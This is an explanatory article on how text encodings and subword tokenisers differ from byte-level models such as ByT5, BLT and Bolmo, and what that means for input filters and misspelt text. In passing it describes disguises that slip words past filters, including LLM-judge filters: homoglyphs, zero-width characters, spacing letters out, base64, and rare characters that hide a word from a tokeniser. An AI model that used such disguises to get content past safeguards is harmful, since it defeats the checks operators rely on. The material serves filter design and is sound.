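# Byte-level language models, text encodings and the filtering of disguised text

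## How does text become something a language model can read?

A byte-level language model reads text as bytes, the eight-bit units in which computers store it. Most language models instead rely on a tokeniser, a separate program that cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list and gives the model the number of each piece. The difference seldom shows with clean, ordinary prose, but it does when somebody misspells a word, copies it from a badly scanned document or disguises it on purpose. It therefore matters to people who build input filters, the programs that check text for unwanted content before another system acts on it. A mail provider, for instance, may want to detect the word "prize" because fake lottery messages often contain it.

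### From characters to bytes

Computers store only numbers, so text needs a numbering scheme. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software now follows, assigns every character a number called its code point. Latin "a" is U+0061, "é" is U+00E9 and the euro sign is U+20AC. The digits after "U+" are hexadecimal (base 16, with A to F standing for ten to fifteen).

Text that looks the same on screen can be stored in different ways. "é" can be a single code point or two, a plain "e" followed by a combining accent (U+0301), and the two versions normally look identical. Normalisation rewrites text into one standard form before a program reads or compares it, partly to remove such differences.

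A code point is a number, so storing it in a file requires a rule for converting it to bytes. One byte has 256 possible values, which programmers write as two hexadecimal digits from 00 to FF. The usual rule is UTF-8, which about 99% of surveyed websites use as of September 2026. UTF-8 uses one to four bytes for each code point, depending on how large the number is.

| Code points | Bytes | Bit layout | Places for the code point |
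|---|---|---|---|
| U+0000 to U+007F | 1 | 0xxxxxxx | 7 |
| U+0080 to U+07FF | 2 | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx | 11 |
| U+0800 to U+FFFF | 3 | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | 16 |
| U+10000 to U+10FFFF | 4 | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | 21 |

Each x stands for one bit of the code point, and the other bits are fixed. Three characters are enough to illustrate this.

- For "a", hexadecimal 61 is 1100001 in binary. That is seven bits, which fit the first layout and give 01100001, or 61 again. The same holds for all 128 characters of ASCII, the older code for English letters, digits and common punctuation: the byte equals the code point.
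- For "é", hexadecimal E9 is 11101001, one bit too long for a single byte. The second layout has eleven places, so pad the number to 00011101001 and cut it into 00011 and 101001. Putting 110 in front of the first part and 10 in front of the second gives 11000011 10101001, or C3 A9.
- For "€", hexadecimal 20AC is 0010000010101100 in sixteen bits. Cut it into 0010, 000010 and 101100, add the fixed bits, and the result is 11100010 10000010 10101100, or E2 82 AC.

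Most emoji need the four-byte layout. For example, the trophy, U+1F3C6, becomes F0 9F 8F 86. The word "prize" is plain ASCII, so its five letters take five bytes: 70 72 69 7A 65.

In UTF-8, every byte after the first in a character begins with the bits 10, and no first byte does. A program can therefore start anywhere in a text and find the beginning of the current character by stepping back at most three bytes. UTF-8 also allows only the shortest possible byte sequence for each code point. Many early decoders accepted longer sequences too, so a character written in a longer form could pass a security check undetected and still be decoded by the next program.

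### From characters to subword tokens

A neural network computes with lists of numbers (vectors), so each unit of text has to be converted into one. The tokeniser's vocabulary assigns each piece of text an integer, which identifies a row in a table of vectors the model learned in training. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenisers. Their paper, *TokSuite*, uses the word "dogs" to show why it matters how a tokeniser splits text. If the pieces are "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog", but if "dogs" is a single piece, the model has to learn it separately.

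A fixed vocabulary of whole words can't cover all text, because people keep making new words. Translation systems of the mid-2010s typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) tested an English–German system with a much larger vocabulary of 300,000 source words and one catch-all symbol for the rest. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was zero on the 1,168 test words absent from its training data. Their own system, which built rare words from smaller parts, scored 33.6%. A word-level system that looked up unknown words in a separate dictionary scored slightly higher, at 36.8%, but it needed the dictionary as a second component.

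Sennrich and colleagues used byte pair encoding (BPE), which they adapted from a 1994 data compression algorithm. BPE starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and repeats. The number of merges is the only setting to choose, and the final vocabulary size is that number plus the number of starting characters.

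Suppose a tiny training text contains "prize" ten times, "price" six times, "size" five times and "trip" four times. The starting vocabulary is the eight letters p, r, i, z, e, c, s and t.

1. The pair r+i is the most frequent, with 20 occurrences, so BPE adds "ri".
2. Now p+ri leads with 16, and BPE adds "pri".
3. Next comes z+e with 15, which gives "ze".
4. After that pri+ze leads with 10, and "prize" becomes a single token.

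The tokeniser splits new text into characters and applies the recorded merges in their original order. This turns "prizes" into "prize" and "s". The misspelling "prise" becomes "pri", "s" and "e", because the last two merges have no matching pairs to join. When a small change in spelling breaks a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens like this, it is called fragmentation.

Most tokenisers also split the text at spaces, and often at punctuation, before merging, and merges never cross those splits. As Altıntaş and colleagues point out, this is why a phrase as common as "New York" usually cannot be one token.

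BPE has two well-known relatives. WordPiece, which Google developed and used for its BERT models, also builds larger pieces out of smaller ones, but it picks the pair with the highest value of

score = frequency of the pair ÷ (frequency of the first part × frequency of the second part).

Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, part of a course by the company that hosts many open models, warns that this formula is a best guess, since Google never released its training code. The effect of the division is to favour parts that rarely occur apart. In the "prize" text, t+r occurs only four times, but every "t" stands before an "r", so the pair scores 4 ÷ (4 × 20) = 0.05. The far more frequent r+i scores 20 ÷ (20 × 25) = 0.04 and has to wait. (Real WordPiece also marks pieces from inside a word with a prefix, which this sum leaves out.)

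WordPiece also cuts new text differently. It takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with what remains, without keeping a record of merges. The two procedures can split a word differently even when they have the same vocabulary. In an example from Hugging Face, "hugs" becomes "hug" and "s" by longest match, but "hu" and "gs" by merging.

Unigram works in the opposite direction. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, starts with far too many candidate pieces and throws most of them away. Each piece x has a probability p(x), and the probability of one way of cutting a text is the product over its pieces:

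P(x₁, …, x_M) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M).

The tokeniser chooses the split whose pieces have the highest product of probabilities. If "prize" has probability 0.001, "pri" 0.004 and "ze" 0.01, it keeps the word whole, because the two parts multiply to only 0.00004. The simplest estimate of a piece's probability, which Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* uses, is the count of that piece divided by the count of all pieces. To shrink the vocabulary, Kudo's procedure works out how much worse the model would fit the training text without each piece. It keeps perhaps the most useful 80%, always including single characters, then re-estimates the probabilities and repeats the process.

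A vocabulary usually allows many ways to split the same string. Kudo lists five for "Hello World", and a translation model treats each as an entirely different input. He therefore also uses the probabilities to sample random splits of the training text, so that the model trains on several versions of a word. Without this random splitting, Unigram and BPE gave nearly the same translation quality.

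SentencePiece, a name readers will often meet, is a software package that offers both BPE and Unigram. The name alone therefore does not identify the method, as the survey *Between words and characters* (2021) points out.

### Characters outside the vocabulary

All of these methods build their vocabularies from the characters in their training text, and no training text contains every Unicode character. The older solution is to replace anything the vocabulary lacks with a single symbol, the unknown token. BPE replaces only the missing character, while WordPiece replaces the whole word containing it.

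*Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020) states the rule formally. For a word w, let p be the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches its beginning, and q the rest of the word. The result M(w) is p followed by M(q), with two exceptions: if no such p exists, M(w) is the unknown token, and if M(q) is the unknown token, M(w) is too. Because of the second exception, a failure at any point, even the last letter, turns the whole word into the unknown token. One unusual character can therefore hide an entire word from a filter built on such a tokeniser.

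Byte fallback lets a tokeniser represent characters missing from its vocabulary by writing them as UTF-8 bytes. The designers add the 256 byte values to the vocabulary and can then leave rare characters out deliberately. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) reports that the designers of the tokeniser for GPT-SW3, a Nordic language model, kept enough characters to cover 99.99% of the training text and represented the rest as bytes.

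*SMILE* (2023), which presents a benchmark for social media text, tested this by replacing the 256 rarest tokens of a general-purpose tokeniser with bytes and training a new model. The model scored 0.87 points higher on posts full of typos and emoji, although it had seen no social media text in training. The same change gave no benefit with a tokeniser and model trained on social media, presumably because that vocabulary already included the necessary emoji and abbreviations.

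Fallback bytes also stay separate from the text around them, because BPE merges do not apply to them. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes a character written this way as in effect a boundary in the text. Letters before the character cannot merge with letters after it.

### Byte-level BPE and byte-level models

Byte-level BPE is a subword tokeniser, though its name invites confusion with byte-level language models. It runs the merging procedure described above, but starts from the 256 byte values instead of from characters. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* breaks down the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, into 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker. Such a tokeniser can encode any string, since every string is made of bytes. But the model still receives subword tokens, so "prize" is likely to arrive as one token and "prise"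 as something else.

A byte-level model takes bytes as its input units and has no learned vocabulary of text pieces. Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models*, trained one that read raw UTF-8 and predicted the next of 256 possible values. On a standard test of English text, its perplexity of 23.0 (lower is better) matched that of a slightly larger word-based model, while the best word-based model in their comparison reached 21.8. ByT5, a later byte-level model from Google, has a vocabulary of 259 entries, consisting of the bytes and a few control symbols.

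The table shows what each kind of model receives for "prizé", assuming that the tokenisers have the pieces from the small training text above and no "é" among their characters.

| Method | Units that reach the model |
|---|---|
| WordPiece | unknown |
| BPE without byte fallback | pri, z, unknown |
| BPE with byte fallback | pri, z, C3, A9 |
| Byte-level BPE | pri, z, then C3 and A9, or one token for both if training merged them |
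| Byte-level model | 70, 72, 69, 7A, C3, A9 |

Even specialists sometimes confuse these categories. Altıntaş and colleagues list GPT-2 under byte fallback, but its vocabulary was built from bytes, so it needs no fallback.

Merging bytes can produce tokens that are only fragments of characters. Wang, Cho and Gu (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation with Byte-Level Subwords*, found such fragments in 35% to 51% of tokens for Japanese–English text, depending on vocabulary size, and in about 4% to 7% for English–German. Most developers still merge bytes because a model needs more computation for every extra unit, and merging makes sequences shorter. In the same paper's data, an average English sentence took 143 units as raw bytes and 30 with a byte-level BPE vocabulary of 32,000.

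Some writers call byte-level models "token-free". *Between words and characters* objects that UTF-8 is itself a fixed way of cutting up text, designed by a committee that did not have language models in mind. Altıntaş and colleagues found that ByT5 needed 4.40 units for an average English word and 7.72 for a Persian one, because Persian letters take two bytes each. The objection seems fair, but byte-level models still differ in a way that matters for filtering. Changing one letter of "prize" alters one or a few bytes and leaves the others as they were, while a subword tokeniser may split the whole word differently.

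### Input filters and disguised text

An input filter checks text before it reaches the system that will act on it, such as a chatbot or mail server, and that system receives only what the filter lets through. The text can be a message that somebody sends, or a web page or document that an AI system has fetched.

The simplest filter is a word list. It compares the text with stored strings and reports any match. This is fast and predictable, but a list containing "prize" will block both a lottery fraud and a newsletter about the Nobel Prize. A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as wanted or unwanted. It turns the text into tokens, characters or bytes, computes a score, and blocks the text if the score passes a threshold set by the operator. A stricter threshold catches more fraud but also raises more false alarms. A third kind of filter uses a language model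 as a judge. The model receives the text with a written policy and outputs a judgement on whether the text breaks it. A judge can usually take more context into account than a word list, but it costs far more per message, so an operator may run the cheaper checks first and send only doubtful cases to the judge.

Each kind of filter depends on the stored form of the text, and several disguises change that form while leaving the word readable to a person or recoverable by a program. A homoglyph is a character that looks the same as another but has a different code point, as Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) looks like Latin "a" (U+0061). A zero-width character is a code point that takes up no visible space when displayed. Character splitting puts spaces or punctuation between the letters of a word, as in "p r i z e". Base64 is a reversible encoding that writes every three bytes as four characters from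 a 64-character alphabet, so "prize" becomes "cHJpemU=", with the equals sign padding the last group.

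## How does a model read raw bytes, and can it take text in any encoding?

A byte-level model accepts any string of bytes, because each of the 256 possible byte values has a row in its input table. Its ability to interpret them depends on the text it saw in training. Following a word through such a model shows why, and also why it takes more computation to run.

### ByT5: an ordinary Transformer on bytes

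Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) based ByT5 on mT5, a multilingual Google model with a SentencePiece vocabulary. They changed as little as possible so that any difference in results would come from using bytes. Both models are Transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Each Transformer layer has an attention step, in which every position draws on the vectors at other positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. ByT5 has two stacks of these layers, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output.

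The word "prize" passes through the model as follows.

1. The software hands over the stored bytes, 70 72 69 7A 65.
2. Each byte selects a row from the model's table of 259 vectors. The three rows that do not belong to byte values are for padding, the end of the text, and an unknown token that the designers kept only by convention and never use.
3. The five vectors go through the encoder. After a few layers the vector at "z" also carries information about the letters around it.
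4. The decoder produces the answer one byte at a time, consulting the encoder's vectors at every step.

In the second-smallest mT5, the vocabulary tables take up 66% of all parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In the ByT5 of the same size they take up 0.1%, and Xue and colleagues used the difference for larger layers. They also made the encoder three times as deep as the decoder, for example 36 layers against 12, where mT5 has 24 of each. They reason that a subword model can look up a vector for "prize" that already carries the word's meaning, while a byte-level model needs layers to assemble the word from letters. A comparison of three smaller versions supports this. On XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the version with a deep encoder scored 78.3%, an even split 75.4% and a deep decoder 73.5%, although the first had the fewest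 parameters.

Xue and colleagues trained ByT5, like mT5, to fill gaps in text. The gaps in mT5's training text averaged three tokens, but three missing bytes are often just the end of a word, so they raised the average to 20 bytes. They also trained a variant that reads whole characters, with a vocabulary of 47,198. It did slightly worse than ByT5 on all three tests, perhaps because it reserves parameters for very rare characters.

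On GLUE, a collection of English classification tasks, the smallest ByT5 scored 80.5 and the smallest mT5 scored 75.6, but the largest mT5 led the largest ByT5 by 90.7 to 90.1. ByT5 saw only about a quarter as much text, because both models trained on the same number of units and a byte holds less text than a token. The result for small models is encouraging for filters, which are often small classifiers. However, much of the gain probably comes from freeing the parameters that mT5 uses for its huge multilingual vocabulary, and replacing an English-only subword model with a byte-level one would free fewer parameters.

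### Grouping bytes into patches

ByT5 runs every encoder layer on every input byte. More efficient attention helps only to a limited extent, because the feed-forward layers do most of the computation in a large model. BLT, a Meta model introduced in *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024), therefore groups neighbouring bytes into patches and runs its large network once per patch.

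The question is where to cut. Cutting after every fourth byte is easy, but it splits the same word differently depending on what precedes it: "a prize" becomes "a pr" and "ize", while "the prize" becomes "the ", "priz" and "e". Cutting at spaces works for English but not for languages written without them, and it leaves no way to adjust the average patch size. BLT cuts where the text is hard to predict. A small byte-level model with 100 million parameters reads the text first and assigns a probability to every possible next byte. The entropy of that prediction measures its uncertainty:

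H(xᵢ) = −Σᵥ p(xᵢ = v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) × log₂ p(xᵢ = v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all 256 byte values v. If the next byte is certain, the entropy is 0 bits. With four equally likely candidates it is 2 bits, and with all 256 equally likely it is 8. A byte starts a new patch if its entropy exceeds a threshold θ, which the developers set to get the average patch size they want.

Here is how this might work for "won a prize", with invented entropies and a threshold of 2 bits.

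| Byte | w | o | n | space | a | space | p | r | i | z | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| New patch? | yes | | | | yes | | yes | | | | |

The patches are "won ", "a " and "prize", so the large network takes three steps instead of eleven. But patches don't have to match words. In an example from Pagnoni and colleagues, the "G" of "George R.R. Martin" is one patch and the rest of the name is another.

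A second rule starts a new patch when the increase in entropy from the previous value, H(xᵢ) − H(xᵢ₋₁), is large enough. Pagnoni and colleagues used this rule for their largest run because repetitive text becomes so predictable that a fixed threshold on entropy itself produces longer and longer patches.

Once it has the boundaries, BLT processes the text in three stages.

- A small local encoder gives each byte a vector and adds further vectors for the groups of three to eight bytes that end there. For the "e" of "prize" these groups include "ize", "rize" and "prize". A hash function, which turns any string into a number within a fixed range, assigns each group a row in a table, so no group can be missing, though unrelated groups may share a row. The encoder then combines the bytes of each patch into one vector.
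- The large network, called the latent Transformer, runs on the patch vectors.
- A small local decoder turns its output back into bytes.

A misspelling can move the patch boundaries too. In "prixe", the small model computes the entropy at "x" from the preceding bytes, so the wrong letter doesn't cause a patch to start there, but it may well cause one to start at the next byte. The damage should be smaller than with a subword tokeniser, because BLT computes a patch's vector from its bytes, whereas a subword model receives only a token's entry number.

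BLT also has to place boundaries while it generates text, before later bytes exist, so its rule must divide the start of a text the same way whatever follows. BPE does not meet this condition. The small tokeniser from the first section splits "priz" into "pri" and "z" but encodes "prize" as a single token.

Pagnoni and colleagues trained two models of 8 billion parameters with the same amount of computation, one on BLT patches averaging 4.5 bytes and one on tokens from Meta's Llama 3 tokeniser. BLT averaged 61.1 over seven tasks and the subword model 60.0. The comparison slightly favours BLT because the researchers lowered its entropy threshold for the test, which improved its scores but made the large network run more often. In separate experiments, models using patches averaging eight bytes performed about as well as subword models as size grew, and would save nearly half the computation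 when in use.

### Converting a trained subword model

Even so, all the leading language models still read subword tokens at the end of 2025. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because researchers usually train byte-level models from scratch and cannot keep up with the constant improvements in data and training methods that subword models receive. In December 2025 the team instead tried converting a finished model, Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept its large Transformer and replaced the parts at either end with a local encoder and a local decoder, much as in BLT.

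The old Transformer had learned to work with tokens, so the patches should begin and end where the old tokeniser would have cut. This is harder than it sounds, because tokenisers look ahead. The small tokeniser from the first section ends a token after "pri" in "pri!", but not in "prize", and a program that has read only as far as the "i" cannot know which case it is dealing with. Bolmo therefore looks one byte ahead. Its boundary score after byte t is

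bₜ = ½ × (1 − cos(W₁eₜ₊₁, W₂eₜ)),

where eₜ and eₜ₊₁ are the vectors of the byte and its successor, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. The cosine is 1 when the two transformed vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the score lies between 0 and 1. A score above a threshold means a boundary. The predictor soon agreed with the old tokeniser on more than 99% of bytes. When Bolmo writes, there is no next byte to look at, so it chooses from 512 options: each byte value with a boundary after it, and each without.

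In the first of two training stages, Minixhofer and colleagues froze the large Transformer and trained the new parts to imitate the ones they replaced. The boundary predictor learned to split text where the tokeniser did. The local encoder learned to produce patch vectors that had the same effect, four layers into the Transformer, as the old token vectors. The local decoder learned to give each patch the probability that Olmo 3 gave the corresponding token.

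P(p) × P(r | p) × P(i | pr) × P(z | pri) × P(e, then a boundary | priz) ≈ P("prize").

The second stage trained the whole model to predict the next byte, using about 173 billion bytes of text. This took less than 1% of a typical budget for training from scratch.

Bolmo fits the definition of a byte-level model only loosely. It adds to each byte's vector the old model's vector for the longest token that ends at that byte, so it keeps part of the learned vocabulary. Minixhofer and colleagues report that a larger local encoder could generally do the same job but would take more compute to run.

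| Test area | Bolmo 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and character tasks | 75.1 | 56.0 |
| Code | 40.7 | 39.5 |
| Mathematics | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| General question answering | 70.9 | 72.4 |

Bolmo's large lead on character tasks is partly due to its training data, which included exercises of the same kind as one of the tests. Olmo 3 still trailed after further training on the same data. That training also lowered Olmo 3's scores on other tasks, and Minixhofer and colleagues think the same effect explains most of Bolmo's losses there.

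They also found a way to reuse Olmo 3's instruction training in Bolmo with little computation. They subtracted the weights of the base Olmo 3 from those of the instruction-trained version and added the difference to Bolmo's Transformer layers. Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, slightly above the instruction-trained Olmo 3's 66.9%. Somebody with a subword model already trained to judge messages could try the same method, although nobody seems to have tested it on a filter.

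### Accepting an encoding and understanding it

UTF-8 is one of many ways to write text as bytes. The same word looks quite different in others.

| Encoding | Bytes for "prize" |
|---|---|
| UTF-8 | 70 72 69 7A 65 |
| UTF-16, low byte first | 70 00 72 00 69 00 7A 00 65 00 |
| UTF-16, high byte first | 00 70 00 72 00 69 00 7A 00 65 |
| EBCDIC, from IBM mainframes | 97 99 89 A9 85 |

A byte-level model can take in all four lines without any unknown tokens. But a model trained on UTF-8 has learned what 70 72 69 7A 65 means, and that knowledge may not carry over to other encodings. In UTF-16, which uses two bytes for most characters and four for the rest, a zero byte separates the letters of an English word. The zero byte is legal in UTF-8, where it stands for a control character, but it rarely occurs in ordinary text. The letters still appear in the right order, so the model might recover some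 of the meaning. The EBCDIC version shares no bytes with the UTF-8 one, so a model that never saw EBCDIC in training has no basis for interpreting it.

An experiment in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training data is the main obstacle. The researchers inserted a dummy byte between the bytes of English text, which doubles its length much as UTF-16 does, and trained BLT models on the result. The loss was 0.492 bits per byte for the padded text and 0.960 for normal English, where a lower value means better predictions. The padded text has twice as many bytes, so its loss was 0.984 bits per original byte. That is only 2.5% worse than normal English, which means the models had learned to ignore the padding almost completely. The researchers did not test UTF-16 itself, or give padded text to a model trained on normal English, so it is still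 unclear how well an existing model would cope.

Most services convert incoming text to Unicode before it reaches a model, then encode it as UTF-8 for a byte-level model or tokenise it for a subword model. A byte-level model therefore normally receives the word "prize" in a UTF-16 document as the UTF-8 bytes 70 72 69 7A 65. This works only if the software identifies the original encoding correctly. If it mistakes the UTF-8 bytes of "prizé" for Latin-1, an older Western European encoding, the model receives "prizÃ©". For a mail filter that has to open attachments, correct decoding probably matters more than a model that tolerates any bytes. However, conversion to Unicode does not decode base64, because base64 text already consists of ordinary ASCII characters.

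### When the output is not valid text

Not every string of bytes is valid UTF-8. The euro sign is E2 82 AC, and if a model writes E2 82 and then a "p", the first two bytes do not form a character. Thirteen of the 256 byte values can never appear in valid UTF-8. A byte-level model can still produce invalid output, because its design gives every byte value some probability at each step.

Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, prove that this is unavoidable for a whole class of models. Let V be the set of units that a model can output, V* the set of all sequences of those units, and U* the set of all well-formed UTF-8 strings. Then

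if V ⊄ U*, then V* ⊄ U*.

If even one unit is ill-formed by itself, the model can produce ill-formed text, because it can output that unit alone. This applies to subword models with byte-level BPE, such as OpenAI's models since GPT-2, and to those with byte fallback, such as Google's Gemma. Training makes such errors rare in practice, and Xue and colleagues never saw ByT5 produce one.

Software that receives the model's output still has to handle any invalid bytes. It can stop with an error, drop the bytes, or replace them with the character U+FFFD. ByT5's own code drops them, which the Unicode standard strongly discourages because joining the text on either side can change its meaning. For example, if the output is "pri", a stray byte C3, and "ze", a filter that searches the raw bytes for "prize" won't find it, but the word appears once another program drops the C3. Replacing the C3 with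 U+FFFD would instead leave a visible mark between "pri" and "ze".

Many services stream text, displaying it while the model is still generating more. If the bytes E2, 82 and AC arrive one at a time and the software decodes each separately, the user sees replacement characters instead of "€". Decoding pieces of text separately can therefore give a different result from joining them first. Firestone and colleagues trace this bug through several widely used programs for running language models. The usual fix is to keep the raw bytes of an incomplete character in a buffer until the rest arrive. An output filter that checks text as it streams needs the same buffer.

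Programs that force a model's output to follow a fixed format can also run into the problem. One such program, SynCode, checked its rules character by character and crashed in all 100 trials of a task that required an emoji. After Firestone and colleagues rewrote it to check bytes, it stopped crashing, and the model chose the right emoji in 62% of the trials.

### The cost of long sequences

A byte-level model without patches has to process far more units. ByT5's training window of 1,024 bytes holds at most about 230 English words or 130 Persian ones, based on the units per word that Altıntaş and colleagues counted. Xue and colleagues found that byte sequences were on average 4.1 times as long as mT5's token sequences, ranging from 2.5 times for Maltese to 9 times for Khmer. The feed-forward work grows in proportion to the length. Attention compares every position with every other, so its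 work grows with the square of the length, and a sequence 4.1 times as long needs about 17 times as many comparisons.

How much slower this makes a model depends on the task. ByT5 was about as fast as mT5 at giving the pronunciation of single words, but 3.7 to 6.4 times slower at summarising documents. The gap was widest on XNLI, where the model reads two sentences and answers with a single digit. ByT5 was 6.4 to 9.5 times slower on that task. Unfortunately, a filter works in a similar way, reading a whole message and outputting one label.

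Patches remove most of this penalty. Minixhofer and colleagues found that Bolmo took about 1 second to read 72,000 bytes, compared with 0.8 seconds for Olmo 3, and wrote about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150. Bolmo became faster than Olmo 3 once its patches averaged about 6.6 bytes, but it lost some accuracy. These timings are for one text at a time. A busy service processes many texts together, which is harder with patches because texts with the same number of bytes can have different numbers of patches. Minixhofer and colleagues leave that problem to later work.

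### Byte-level and subword models in 2026

Whether bytes or subwords give the better model depends on what the comparison holds constant. Wang, Luo and colleagues compared the two in Transformers without patches in *Byte Language Models* (October 2026). With the same number of parameters, the byte-level models predicted text better. With the same amount of training computation, the subword models did better at every budget tested. Both results arise because a byte-level model takes about four times as many steps to read a text, so it does more computation with each parameter but also uses more of a fixed computing budget.

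Wang and colleagues also ran the text through the layers of their subword models four times instead of once, which adds computation without adding parameters. This closed most of the gap in prediction, so much of the byte-level models' advantage at equal size seems to come from extra computation. Computation does not explain all of it, since the byte-level model with 1 billion parameters scored 99.6% on a test of manipulating letters and words, while its subword counterpart scored 76.4%.

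The comparison was also not quite even. Only the byte-level models used BLT's hashed byte groups and a training method that processed four bytes at a time for the first 30% of training, which nearly doubled the amount of text they were trained on. Both aids are reasonable, and Wang and colleagues report that subword models gain less from them, but the headline result compares byte-level models that had these aids with subword models that didn't. The largest models had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

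Limisiewicz and colleagues asked a more general question: for a given amount of training computation, how many bytes should each unit contain? They trained 988 BLT models with average patch sizes from one to twelve bytes and fitted the loss L as a function of the computation C (in arithmetic operations) and the bytes per unit T:

L = L₀ × C^γ + F × log²(C^δ × T ÷ T₀) + E.

The first term falls as computation grows, because γ is negative. The second is a penalty for choosing the wrong unit size, and it disappears when T = T₀ ÷ C^δ. For English, the best size was 3.7 bytes at 10²⁰ operations and 3.3 bytes at 2 × 10²¹, both smaller than the average Llama 3 token, which is 4.57 bytes. Single bytes were clearly too small and twelve-byte patches too large.

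They also trained 320 models on conventional units. The table gives the lowest loss in bits per byte for three of them. The finest units are characters, which in English are nearly the same as bytes. The middle column is for a BPE tokeniser with 90% of its vocabulary disabled.

| Training computation | Characters (1.01 bytes) | Reduced BPE (3.71 bytes) | Full BPE (4.57 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.268 | 1.082 | 1.064 |
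| 10²⁰ | 1.052 | 0.955 | 0.946 |
| 10²¹ | 0.925 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.848 |

Characters have a higher loss than full BPE at every budget, but the gap shrinks from 19% in the first row to 6% in the last. The formula cannot establish how much computation single bytes would need to catch up, because the two sets of fitted values give very different estimates. Setting T to 1 gives about 10³⁶ operations with the values fitted to BLT, which no computer could carry out. With the values fitted to conventional units, it gives somewhat less than 10²⁵, which the largest training runs already exceed.

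For now, a developer with a fixed training budget does better with units of three or four bytes than with single bytes. Patches can provide such units without a fixed vocabulary. Plain byte-level models may form something similar by themselves. When Wang and colleagues had a byte-level model copy a string of words, attention in its middle layers concentrated on the ends of words, even after they had removed the spaces. Seven of the model's 28 layers could work on groups of about four bytes without retraining and with little loss of accuracy.

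This regularity also makes text generation easier to speed up in byte-level models. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several bytes or subwords ahead and the large model checks them all at once. Wang and colleagues found that their large byte-level model accepted 3.4 times as many drafted bytes per check as the subword model accepted subwords. With the better draft model, both covered about 9.5 bytes of text per check, so the method offsets much of the extra work of generating text in bytes. It would barely speed up a filter that reads a long message and outputs one label.

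## How much better do byte-level models cope with misspelt and noisy text?

Byte-level models need extra computation, and the benefit researchers most often claim for them is better tolerance of misspelt text. These models do have an advantage, but in the best-controlled comparison it is small and varies between languages, and one subword tokeniser does better still. The advantage concerns accidental errors, which are a different problem from deliberate disguise.

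### What a typo does to the input

Suppose somebody types "przie" instead of "prize". The bytes 70 72 69 7A 65 become 70 72 7A 69 65, so two bytes swap places and the other three don't move. The small tokeniser from the first section encodes "prize" as one token, but it has no merge for any pair of neighbours in "przie", so it splits the misspelling into five single letters.

Real tokenisers have far more merges and usually split text into larger pieces. Altıntaş and colleagues list how several of them split "doctor" and the typo "doctro".

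| Tokeniser | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc, tro |
| Comma | do, ctor | doc, tro |
| ByT5 | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

mBERT is the multilingual version of Google's BERT, and Comma is an open model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text. In the first three rows, the misspelling turns one familiar token into two or three fragments. Comma splits even the correct word, and the misspelt version shares none of its pieces.

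Fragmentation does not explain every failure. A very common typo such as "teh" may have its own token if the tokeniser was trained on web text. A typo can also produce another real word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", six of their fourteen models stopped choosing the right answer, although both words have their own tokens. Sometimes a tokeniser even splits the misspelling better than the correct word. The tokeniser of Google's Gemma 2 splits the Turkish word "saatteki" ("in the hour") into "sa", "atte" and "ki", which mean little, but it splits the misspelling "saatdeki" into the root "saat" and two proper endings.

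A byte-level model has its own difficulty with typos. Most of the bytes are familiar, but the sequence may not have appeared in its training data, and the model's layers still have to connect that sequence with the right word. Only experiments can show how well they do this.

### Tests with artificial noise

Xue and colleagues compared ByT5 with mT5 on text that they had damaged in five ways:

- dropping each character with a probability of 10%
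- picking 20% of the characters and repeating each one to three times
- capitalising every letter and putting spaces around it
- capitalising every letter
- choosing capital or small at random for each letter.

This is a heavy dose. If each letter has a 10% chance of disappearing, "prize" comes through intact only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

The table shows how many percentage points each model lost on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Both models had 1.23 billion parameters, and on clean text mT5 scored 81.1% and ByT5 79.7%. The "unseen" columns show the loss when only the test data contained noise, and the "trained" columns show the loss when the training data contained it too.

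| Noise | mT5, unseen | ByT5, unseen | mT5, trained | ByT5, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped characters | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Repeated characters | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Spaced-out capitals | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

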